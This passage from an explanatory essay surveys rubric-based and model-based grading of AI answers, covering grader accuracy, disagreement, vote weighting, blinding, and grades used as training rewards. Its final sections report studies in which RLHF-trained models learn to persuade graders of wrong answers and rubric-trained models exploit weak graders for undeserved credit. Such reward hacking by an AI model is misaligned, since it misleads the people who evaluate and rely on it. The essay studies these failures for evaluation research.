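Checklists save expert time only if a non-expert or a model can apply them. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, contains 2,458 cases in which a grader must decide whether a research report or the record of an AI agent's coding work meets one criterion. Two groups of people labelled every case and settled their disagreements by rechecking the evidence.

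Peng and colleagues measured accuracy separately for criteria that the work met and criteria that it didn't, then averaged the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model on research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the most accurate on coding, at 89.4%. The trained annotators' original labels were 94.5% and 90.5% accurate, respectively, when compared with the final labels. The best models were about as accurate as the annotators, at least on clear criteria. The researchers had removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, and they did not test law or medicine.

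The models mostly erred by accepting partial evidence as enough or by adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one case, a coding assistant had been told to keep passwords secret and not to reveal its instructions. It refused to share a password but revealed the secret rule when explaining why. The model grader marked the assistant as having kept its instructions hidden, based on the correct refusal.

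At 94.7% accuracy, a grader makes about one mistake per 20 criteria, and if the errors are independent, only about a third of 20-item checklists will be entirely right. A mistake on an ordinary criterion changes the score by a few points, but a mistake on a gate can reverse the verdict, as it would if the grader accepted the 60-day deadline.

It therefore makes sense to check gates most carefully. Peng and colleagues found that every model they tested lost accuracy, often more than ten points, when it had to check four or five coding criteria at once. Asking the same model three to five times and taking the majority verdict helped, but more votes added little. Yes-or-no criteria also seem more reliable. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a model that marked short science answers agreed well with experts on two-way verdicts but less well as the rubrics became finer.

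### What a rubric allows people to dispute

Even if choices predict expert opinion better, a ranking doesn't show why one answer lost. With a checklist, anyone can see that answer A in the lawsuit example got no points for the deadline, look up the rule and check whether the grader was right. If the checklist has the rule wrong, its writer can correct that item without changing the other marks. Graders can then use the same checklist for the next model's answer. For examiners who must be able to justify a grade, as in German law, being able to trace and correct marks may matter more than a higher correlation with expert opinion.

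Separate marks also help developers find weaknesses. Yu and colleagues found that AI answers covered 87% of the required points for questions about basic legal concepts but only 57% when users asked for specific sources. A single score would not have shown this gap. In *Thomson* (2026), Thomson Reuters recommends using such patterns to decide what training data to add and which questions to send to a person. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that rubrics can set different criteria for each question, which makes them more precise than a general scale.

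A list of marks doesn't always show how the grader reached a verdict, though. Yang and colleagues cite research that found halo effects in rubric scoring too. A lawyer who likes an answer may give it the benefit of the doubt on item after item, and the marks will still look like twelve separate findings. Auditors can test for this by having different people mark different criteria.

### Who should write the rubric?

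The person who wrote a question knows its purpose, but may turn their own approach into a grading requirement. When the scientists in Lee and colleagues' study edited AI-written rubrics, they drew on their knowledge of the question's purpose but also turned some personal preferences into requirements. A second specialist can catch such preferences, which is why PRBench had other experts review its criteria.

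Models can draft much of a rubric when an expert has already written a good reference answer. In the DeCE study, a model wrote 979 criteria from the attorneys' answers. Legal experts accepted 87% of them unchanged, revised 117, rejected seven and added 20. One criterion required an answer to cite one of two named cases, and the experts revised it to allow any other relevant case that established the same principles. Without that change, the rubric would have penalised a valid alternative, as an author with ownership bias might.

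The low number of additions may not mean the lists were complete, because reviewers can easily spot a badly worded item on a sensible list but may not think of one that is missing. The attorneys' reference answers had also supplied most of the expertise. Machine-written rubrics look weaker in *Rubricon* (2026), where the best method's average correlation with human rubrics was only 0.428 across four benchmarks. Yang and colleagues note that researchers often assume rubrics drawn from reference answers are as informative as expert-written ones, but that the evidence comes from fields with unusually clear reference answers.

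Another approach is to infer the criteria from experts' choices, which could capture standards the experts hadn't thought to write down. But *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that rubrics built this way can inherit quirks from those choices. A rubric derived from JudgmentBench, for example, might reward length under a label such as "thoroughness".

Experts' choices between answers are probably more useful for testing a rubric than for generating one. After the writer or a model has drafted the rubric, independent specialists could compare several answers of similar length without seeing the criteria. Wherever they prefer the answer with the lower score, the writer should ask them why. In the lawsuit example, they would point to the 60-day deadline, and the writer would add a gate. If they could say only that one answer was more convincing, the writer would have found a quality that the list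 may never capture. The revised rubric then needs testing on new answers, because a writer can always add enough criteria to explain choices already made.

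## What do the disagreements reveal, and how should grades be combined?

Disagreement can reveal a fault in the question or its reference answer, a difference between the graders, or an unsettled issue in the field. The right way to combine grades depends on the cause. Averaging reduces the effect of careless mistakes, but it can't correct a wrong reference answer, and it hides a real dispute.

If one dietitian passes an AI answer to the pancreatic cancer question and another fails it, one or more of the seven causes below could explain the disagreement. Each cause produces a different pattern over many answers.

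| Cause | Pattern in the grades | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | Graders who see the reference fail answers that able graders without it pass | Specialists solve the question without the reference | Correct the reference and regrade |
| Ambiguous question | Graders split on one question, each consistent with their own reading | Reword the question or add the missing facts, then regrade | Keep the new wording or accept both readings |
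| Unequal knowledge | Better-informed graders side together against the rest | Show everyone the evidence | Give informed graders more weight |
| Different weights on agreed qualities | Graders agree on each quality but not overall | Score the qualities separately | Publish separate scores or fix the weights in advance |
| Real dispute in the field | Graders split the same way on many related questions | Discuss the evidence and see whether the split remains | Report both verdicts |
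| Different strictness | One grader marks lower throughout but ranks answers the same way | Compare averages on the same answers | Adjust for each grader's average |
| Carelessness | Scattered errors, even on easy answers | The same person regrades without seeing the first grade | Average more grades or replace the grader |

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) warns that people who misidentify the cause of a disagreement are likely to choose the wrong remedy. Retraining helps graders who ignored the instructions, but not graders whose instructions were unclear. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates random variation, which more graders can average out, from systematic variation, which they can't.

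### Testing for each cause

Researchers can look for wrong reference answers by having models grade the same answers with and without the reference. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave five models deliberately false solutions to school and textbook physics questions. The average error of the models' combined marks was 13% of the available marks with no solution, 32% with a false one and 8% with a correct one. A sharp change in the marks on one question is therefore a reason to recheck its reference, but not proof that the reference is wrong, because correct solutions changed the marks too. A specialist still has to solve the question, but an auditor could use this test to decide where to start on a benchmark with as many faults as the original FrontierMath.

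Ambiguity seems to cause more disagreement among physicians than medical uncertainty does. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts on whether AI answers met particular criteria. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, 13.4% where the question was clear but medicine had no settled answer, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Perhaps when medicine has no settled answer, physicians can still agree that a good response should admit the uncertainty.

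Nobody reworded those questions and had physicians grade the answers again, so the comparison doesn't prove that clearer questions would bring agreement. Missing information also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) offers a way to test clearer questions by adding follow-up questions and answers to vague queries such as "Is coffee good for you?" Graders who split over an answer to that question might agree once they know the person asking is pregnant.

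Showing graders the evidence can reveal whether they disagreed because one knew something the other didn't. In one case described in *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a medical expert had found no error in an AI answer but changed the verdict after reading comments on it. In another, the expert and a fact checker still disagreed after seeing the comments and evidence. But a grader may change a verdict out of deference, as some of Hwang and colleagues' experts may have done when they switched to a model's judgment. Graders should therefore see the source, such as the guideline or the court's ruling, and not just someone else's conclusion.

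Disagreements caused by different weights are easier to identify. Suppose two lawyers agree that memo A deserves 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, while memo B deserves 6 and 9. The one who gives accuracy 70% of the weight prefers A, by 7.8 to 6.9, and the one who gives clarity 70% prefers B, by 8.1 to 6.2. Their only remaining disagreement is about what the client needs.

A disagreement over principle can look like a difference in strictness. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes mental-health experts who scored how AI replies handled boundaries. One expert gave 92% of the replies a 2, while another spread the scores over 3, 4 and 5. Their explanations showed that they held different clinical philosophies, and the harsher expert had a firm view of what an AI must disclaim. The paper argues that adjudication would have forced one of them to give up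 a professional conviction, and that scores given after further discussion might have reflected conformity instead of judgment.

Discussion is still a useful test if graders record their verdicts and reasons privately before and after it. If a grader changes a verdict after learning a fact, the disagreement came from a gap in knowledge. It is more likely a dispute if the graders remain split after everyone accepts the same facts. Recording the reasons also guards against false agreement. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes three AI agents that chose the same answer to a question about an asymmetrical skull. Two read a sign as showing that a bone was rotated to the right, and the third read it as showing rotation to the left. In a later review, one agent described all the analyses as consistent.

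Differences in strictness matter much less among HealthBench's physicians than among some AI reviewers. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the grading physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 machine-learning papers from 0 to 10, and their average ratings ranged from 3.95 to 8.43. The harshest reviewer rated 7% of the papers worth accepting, and the most lenient 99%. Adjusting for each reviewer's average would remove the difference in strictness, but the reviewers would still disagree about which papers were better, because the rank correlations between them were only 0.15 to 0.66.

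In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rescore business proposals they had graded about three months earlier. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The percentages are all exact eighths, so the sample may have been tiny. Borgohain and Mariathas cite stronger evidence from pathology, where pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since these slides are among the hardest to read. Careless graders would contradict themselves on easy ones too, so a regrading test should include some easy cases.

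A third grader can help when two disagree, but their grade doesn't settle which is right. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a panel of three models disagreed with a human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs. GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades, and agreed with the human on 22 and the panel on 18. The panel therefore probably made no obvious mistake in many of the disputes, although GPT-5.5 may share some of the panel's errors.

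### Weighing votes by reliability

When the question and reference are sound and graders differ mainly in knowledge, more reliable graders should count for more. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the best rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). If a grader is right with probability p, their vote gets the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

This weight is the logarithm of the odds that the grader is right. A grader who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so a pass from them counts as evidence for a fail.

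Suppose a specialist who is right 90% of the time passes an answer, and two crowd raters who are right 60% of the time fail it. Using natural logarithms, the specialist's weight is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Each crowd rater's weight is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, for a combined 0.81. The answer passes, although a simple majority would have failed it. It would take six such crowd raters to outvote the specialist.

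The rule follows from multiplying odds, which logarithms turn into addition. If good and bad answers are equally common, the specialist's pass makes the odds 9 to 1 that the answer is good. The two crowd raters' fails each divide those odds by 1.5, which leaves 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. If only one answer in ten were good, the same three votes would leave a 31% chance, and the answer should fail. The simple rule therefore needs an extra term when good answers are much rarer or more common than bad ones.

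Graders' reliabilities are rarely known, but Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them without knowing the true answers. They were working on patient records, where the people recording a fact make mistakes. The method starts with a provisional verdict on each case, such as the majority's. It estimates each person's error rates against those verdicts, uses the error rates to revise the verdicts, and repeats until neither changes much.

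A simple case with three graders shows why this can work. If two graders are right with probabilities p and q, make independent errors and are equally accurate on good and bad answers, their agreement rate a satisfies

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The specialist above would agree with each crowd rater on 58% of answers, and the crowd raters would agree with each other on 52%. The three pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. For the specialist,

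(2p − 1)² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64

so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and p is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.6 for each crowd rater. We have recovered all three accuracies without an answer key, by assuming only that the graders do better than chance and err independently. In practice this takes a lot of data. An agreement rate of 52% is so close to the 50% expected from coin tosses that it would take about 2,500 answers to tell them apart.

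### When graders share their errors

Now suppose the two crowd raters read the same health website and always give the same verdict. Each is still right 60% of the time and agrees with the specialist on 58% of answers, but they agree with each other on all of them. The calculation then puts the crowd raters' accuracy at 100% and the specialist's at 58%, because it assumes that raters make mistakes independently and so counts the crowd raters' shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

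Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a milder version of this problem in nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another, and Kohli used the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer. To measure how much independent information a panel provides, Kohli calculated its effective number of votes,

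effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

Weighting the votes didn't help much. On Kohli's main dataset, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time and a simple majority vote 72.0%, though the method did slightly better on another dataset. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of those errors may be defensible answers, because the 100 people often disagreed among themselves.

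Models from different companies still tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, that each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Independent errors are useful only if the graders are also accurate. Adding weaker open models to the panel raised the effective number of votes to 3.8 but lowered the panel's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%.

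The best protection is a small set of answers whose correct verdicts are known. Researchers can use it to measure graders' accuracy and shared errors directly, then choose a voting method before applying it to new answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend this approach, and when they tried it on eight datasets about factual accuracy, it led them to choose a plain majority vote every time. But the set can't be too small. If a specialist gets 90 of 100 test answers right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%, which puts the weight of their vote anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.2.

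These methods also fail when experts have a real dispute, because there is no single correct grade to recover. If one mental-health expert gives a reply 2 and another gives it 5, the average of 3.5 suggests the reply is mediocre, which neither expert believes. Dawid and Skene's method can do worse than averaging, because if six experts belong to one school of thought and three to another, it will tend to treat the three as unreliable and give them less weight on every later question.

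### Disagreement as a trigger for human review

If models disagree mainly when they are wrong, people could save time by checking only the answers the models disagree on. Yeadon and colleagues tested this on four kinds of physics work. They averaged the marks from a committee of models, measured the spread of those marks, and checked whether a wider spread went with a larger error against human marks.

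| Work marked | Correlation between disagreement and error |
|---|---|
| School and textbook questions | 0.85 |
| University exam questions | 0.40 |
| Plots made with code | 0.13 |
| Essays | −0.28 |

The trigger worked well on school and textbook questions. The 20% with the most disagreement contained 59% of the total error. If people marked those correctly, the average error on the rest would be 6.5% of the available marks, about half the original 12.7%. Most of these questions were worth only one or two marks and had one correct answer, so when models disagreed, at least one had to be wrong.

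The trigger failed on plots because people and models both marked them reliably. The remaining errors were small differences of degree that had little to do with how much the models disagreed, so choosing plots at random for review would have worked as well. On essays, random choice would have worked better than the trigger. The human markers hardly agreed on which essays were better, with an average rank correlation of 0.05, so the "error" was the distance from an average of conflicting opinions.

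This kind of trigger also can't catch mistakes that all the models make. Without a reference solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers gave zero, and zero to nine answers that the markers gave full marks. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. Every model accepted an answer that was almost seven times too small because it counted the weight of the water but not the pressure of the air above it. The models had to mark without reasoning first, and newer ones might catch this error, but Kohli's results suggest that models would still share other mistakes.

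In Kohli's data, the nine models disagreed on 68% of the items. Reviewing all of those would have caught about 90% of the panel's errors. The remaining errors were in unanimous verdicts, so reviewers should also check a random sample of those.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) already uses such a trigger. Two models grade every output, and if they disagree on more than 25% of outputs in any part of the test, a person reviews all the disagreements. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents researchers from choosing whichever rule gives better results. But if the models disagree on 20%, nobody has to review any of the disagreements, even though some may be serious.

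### Hiding who wrote the answer

Graders can also disagree because they know, or think they know, who wrote an answer. The remedy is blinding, or hiding that information. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment that measured this effect with 556 people and 13 models. The experiment paired 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, with GPT-4's own version of each. Graders chose which version matched the style better. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw the human and AI labels swapped.

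| Labels | People chose the AI's version | Models chose the AI's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Swapped minus true | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

Both groups favoured text labelled as human-written, and the models did so much more strongly. More neutral labels, tested only on models, had a similar effect. The effect may be smaller for specialist answers, because literary style leaves more room for taste than a drug dose does. Liu and colleagues found the opposite preference in models that saw no labels, which favoured AI-written research plans. A model grader may therefore favour AI-style writing only when it isn't labelled as AI-written.

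Leysen and colleagues tested how labels describing AI use affect reviews of scientific work. They took real submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that requires a statement of how authors used AI, changed only that statement, and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI reviewers. Saying that AI had helped with the writing, code or research made no significant difference. Three reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' review. All six gave significantly lower ratings when it said that AI had done everything, with drops of 0.2 to 4.1 points out of 10.

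Small penalties can change decisions. The researchers simulated a conference that accepts the 27% of papers rated highest by a single AI reviewer. With the reviewers that penalised the agent statement, disclosing an agent's work made an accepted paper 8 to 18 percentage points more likely to lose its place than simply reviewing it again did.

Leysen and colleagues argue that even if experiments run by an AI deserve more suspicion, a reviewer should respond by checking the code and data, whereas these reviewers lowered their ratings without checking anything. They suggest that conferences keep requiring the statement but consider withholding it from AI reviewers. Withholding it seems right for judging a paper's quality, and removes a reason for authors to understate what the AI did. Someone deciding which papers to audit for invented data could still use the statement.

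Graders should also not see each other's verdicts until they have recorded their own. Blinding can't always hide who wrote an answer. The physicists in Liu and colleagues' study correctly identified most AI-written plans from the text alone. Blinding also doesn't remove ownership bias, because an author will recognise their own method in an answer even if it carries no name.

### When to report a split verdict

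Graders should report a disagreement if it remains after the tests and would change what someone does. Before the tests, a disagreement may only mean that the question needs rewording. The number of graders also matters, because when only two physicians grade a case and they disagree, readers can't tell whether the profession is divided or one of them holds an unusual view. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had exactly two graders.

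Some disagreements don't matter in practice. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior specialist in blood diseases settled disagreements between two annotators and recorded whether each was clinically significant. A single verdict is enough if one annotator has left out a detail that wouldn't affect treatment, but a doctor reading the result needs to know about both conclusions if they would lead to different treatment.

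Requiring graders to choose a single verdict can also hide why they disagree. If ten specialists must each choose pass or fail and they split evenly, all ten may consider either verdict reasonable, or each half may consider the other's verdict unreasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines an alternative in which graders mark every verdict they consider reasonable. All ten would mark both verdicts in the first case, and none would in the second.

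A useful report gives the number of graders on each side and their main reasons, for example that seven of ten therapists passed a reply and three failed it because it didn't tell the user to seek professional help. The report can still include one overall verdict, as First Proof's editors did alongside their description of the referees' opinions.

For safety, a minority's objection may need to be acted on even when the combined vote is a pass. In the earlier example, the combined votes of the specialist and two crowd raters left a 20% chance that the answer was bad, which is too high for advice about taking ibuprofen with warfarin. If two of ten doctors say an answer recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, someone should look up the interaction before a patient sees the answer.

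## What happens when a grade becomes a training reward?

A model trained on grades learns to write answers that its graders like, whether or not the answers are good. Random grading mistakes mostly slow training down. But if the graders share a bias, the model learns to exploit it, and hiring more graders of the same kind does little to stop this.

### Two ways to turn grades into rewards

Yang and colleagues explain that when a computer can't check an answer, developers mostly train models on people's choices or on rubrics. A reward model learns to predict people's choices. Developers adjust it until its scores make people's actual choices as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model then scores new answers that no person has read, so the reward is a guess about what people would have preferred.

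With a rubric, the points that an answer earns become the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

reward = (Σ⁺ wᵢxᵢ + Σ⁻ |wᵢ|(1 − xᵢ)) / Σ |wᵢ|

where wᵢ is the number of points for a criterion and xᵢ is 1 if the criterion describes the answer and 0 if not. The first sum covers merits and the second covers faults, so an answer earns points for each fault it avoids. Under a rubric with three one-point merits and a one-point fault, an empty reply would score 0.25.

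Those free points don't matter in training, because only differences between the answers' scores count. In Mahmoud and colleagues' method, the model writes several answers to the same question. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A grader's strictness therefore has little effect on training, even though it can cause a student to fail.

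*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats marking against an answer key as the simplest rubric, one with a single criterion. Yang and colleagues cite its finding that, in medicine and science, training on rubrics worked better than training on one overall score from a model grader. Rubrics with more criteria can also help when an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that rewarding only the final answer ignores the reasoning, and describes mathematics rubrics that penalise bogus steps on the way to a correct result.

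### Random error and shared bias

Suppose a grader makes random mistakes and passes 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. Good answers earn 0.6 more reward on average, so training still moves the model in the right direction. If the grader passes 60% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, the difference shrinks to 0.2, and the developer needs more than 13 times as many graded answers to detect it as reliably.

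Random errors can become systematic, though. A reward model fitted to a few thousand choices may learn a coincidence, such as a run of winning answers that happened to use bullet points. It will then give higher scores to answers with bullet points on every question.

Choosing the best-graded of several answers is a simple stand-in for training that shows the effect of a bias shared by all graders. In this model, each grade is the sum of the answer's true quality, the shared bias (such as a liking for confident prose), and the individual grader's random error. The three parts are uncorrelated and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average of k graders' grades has a variance of 2 + 1/k.

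The highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning grade is about 1.54 × √(2 + 1/k). Quality contributes 1 of the 2 + 1/k units of variance, and the same share of the winning grade is quality on average. Multiplying the two gives

expected quality = 1.54 / √(2 + 1/k)

| Graders | Quality of the chosen answer | Shared bias in the chosen answer |
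|---|---|---|
| One | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Five | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Unlimited | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| One without the shared bias | 1.09 | 0 |
| Perfect grading | 1.54 | 0 |

An answer picked at random would average 0 in both columns. Adding graders raises the quality of the chosen answer but raises the bias just as much, because averaging removes the random error that obscured both. A single grader with ordinary random error but without the shared bias does as well as an unlimited number of graders who share that bias.

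Training selects much more strongly than choosing the highest-graded of 10 answers does. With 1,000 answers to choose from, the winning answer's quality and the amount by which bias inflates its grade both roughly double.

Quality keeps rising in this example only because the bias is unrelated to it. Suppose instead that padding an answer makes it more impressive but less accurate, giving the bias a correlation of −0.6 with quality, and that the bias is strong, with a standard deviation of 2. Even an unlimited number of graders would then choose an answer with an average quality of −0.19, slightly worse than a random pick. Something similar happens in real training, where researchers call it reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which optimizing a learned reward past a certain point lowered the score from a second reward model that stood in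 for the truth.

### What would each kind of grader teach?

A model trained on grades from authors with ownership bias would learn to reproduce their methods, terms and citations. If hundreds of authors with different tastes wrote the questions, some of the bias would cancel out. But the wording of a question often hints at the approach its author has in mind, and a model could learn to use these hints to match it. The model would then be less likely to suggest approaches the author had never considered, and those suggestions are a large part of what people would want from a system that knows more than the author.

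Some errors in reference answers do more damage than others. A dropped minus sign mostly wastes some training, because it follows no rule that a model could learn. But if an outdated clinical rule appears in many answer keys, the model will learn to repeat it.

Specialists from one school of thought would teach a model to present their side of a dispute as settled. The mental-health experts described earlier disagreed about what an AI should disclaim. A model trained only on the harshest experts' grades would probably add disclaimers everywhere, and one trained only on the others' grades would leave many out. Recruiting 50 more specialists from the same school would teach the model that school's view more precisely.

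With crowd raters, the reward for removing a factual error can be close to zero. In *Style Over Substance*, crowds rated short correct answers almost the same as short answers with major errors. A model trained on such ratings would get little reward for checking a drug dose and much more for sounding clear and warm. It might also learn to agree with users about who was to blame for their troubles, since lay raters often don't notice when a reply does that.

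Model graders would reward the writing style that AI models rate highly and answers that contain the expected words. A grader can also make the same factual mistake as the model it is training, and it would then not penalize that mistake.

### Learning to persuade people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learn to exploit human graders on two tasks, answering questions and writing programs. It concluded that the usual kind of reward taught models to persuade graders even when the models were wrong.

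To test whether the reward was the cause, the researchers also trained models on a perfect reward, given only when the answer was correct or the program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the reward provided no incentive to improve explanations, so they weren't convincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

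So graders can approve wrong answers or reject correct ones. Rewarding only correctness avoids teaching a model to persuade, but it can produce correct answers that people don't trust and can't check. A hospital would have trouble using such a system even if it were always right.

### Gaming a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues ran a comparable test in 2026 with model graders instead of people. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model from OpenAI, graded some runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B graded others. A panel of three leading models from different companies then regraded the answers with the same rubrics. The researchers looked at criteria on which an answer had just started to earn credit from the training grader, and counted how much of this new credit all three panel models rejected.

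| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credit that the whole panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credit that the whole panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

The cheap grader's 83% agreement applies to ordinary answers, but training pushes a model toward answers the grader gets wrong. By the end of training, about two-thirds of the additional credit the grader gave in medicine was undeserved. A developer who tests a grader only before training will therefore overestimate its accuracy.

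Scores on HealthBench, the medical benchmark described earlier, confirmed the damage. The model trained with the weak grader scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, although its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, instead of 7 billion, exploited the weak grader in the same way.

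The graders' mistakes were mostly mundane. In 36% of the 53,447 cases, the grader gave full credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. On the diet question, that would mean giving credit for "recommends more calories and protein" to a reply that mentions only calories. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic, which would be like counting any mention of enzymes as advice on matching the dose to the fat in a meal.

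The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, with nearly the same proportion of each type. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the mistakes reflect the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than one model's weaknesses. That may be right, but OpenAI made both graders and the model that described each mistake for the researchers to sort.

Better grading did not fix the rubrics. Even when a model was trained with the strong grader, judge models that used the rubric preferred its answers, while those that judged without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. No criterion in these datasets carried negative points, so answers lost no points for padding or false claims. All the judges were models, and nobody asked physicians which answers they preferred.

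Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second grader. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns what the rubric rewards, the difference shrinks. The measure followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and with the weak grader it peaked or levelled off in mid-training, when the panel's scores did. Developers can use it to decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal that the rubric left something out, because it measures only how well the model has learned the rubric.

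*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a more direct check, in which a stronger grader from another company regrades the model's answers every 20 steps. If the training grader's scores diverge from the stronger grader's, the model is probably exploiting the training grader. To reduce this, the method randomly drops some criteria at every step, so the model never trains on quite the same rubric twice. Exploiting a particular loophole then earns less reward, but dropping criteria can't add one that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* fixes faults in the rubric before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the rubric during training in response to the model's errors. Revising seems better for missing criteria, though someone still has to notice what is missing. A few specialists could help by comparing answers from before and after training, without seeing the rubric.

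Users may already see the effects of such training in released models. In his November 2026 review of GPT-6.2 Astra, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the model seemed "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which might not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and it doesn't show which rewards OpenAI used.

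### Training on grades that conflict

When graders disagree, developers can average their grades, train the reward model to predict how much the grades will vary, or drop the disputed answers.

Reward models average graders' preferences by default. If 70% of specialists prefer answer A to answer B, a reward model fitted to their choices learns to score A higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether every specialist found the choice hard or two camps were each certain. Averaging loses nothing important if the disagreement comes from carelessness, but in a real dispute the model learns to score the majority's answer higher.

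Suppose ten specialists give two answers grades out of 10. All of them give answer X a 6. Seven give answer Y a 9, and three give it a 1 because they think it is dangerous. Y has the higher average, 6.6, so using the average as the reward trains the model towards Y. A reward model that also predicts the spread of grades can subtract a penalty for it. The standard deviation of Y's grades is about 3.7, and subtracting half of that lowers Y's reward to about 4.8, below X's 6.

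The penalty suits medical advice, where a minority may have spotted a real danger. But a model trained this way will also avoid saying anything that a few specialists dispute, even when those specialists are wrong. *RubricArmor* mentions a related safeguard in which developers train several reward models and treat the reward for an answer as suspect if the models' scores differ. This won't catch answers that exploit a bias the models share, because the models will all score those answers highly.

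Dropping disputed answers leaves cleaner data but much less of it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, shows this tradeoff. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement with people outside the pair was 49% afterwards. Among the judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion, agreement was 68%, but these made up less than a fifth of the total.

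Requiring a gap of at least two points between the proposals' scores raised agreement to 83% and removed more than two-thirds of the remaining pairs. A model trained only on the pairs that were left would learn to recognise clear differences but get no guidance on close calls, where researchers most need help.

The recorded discussions suggest that dropping every dispute would also discard useful information. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Those errors are worth removing. But 23% of cases came from different expectations about, for example, whether a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Someone deciding which research to fund would want to know about both.

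### Judging safety research

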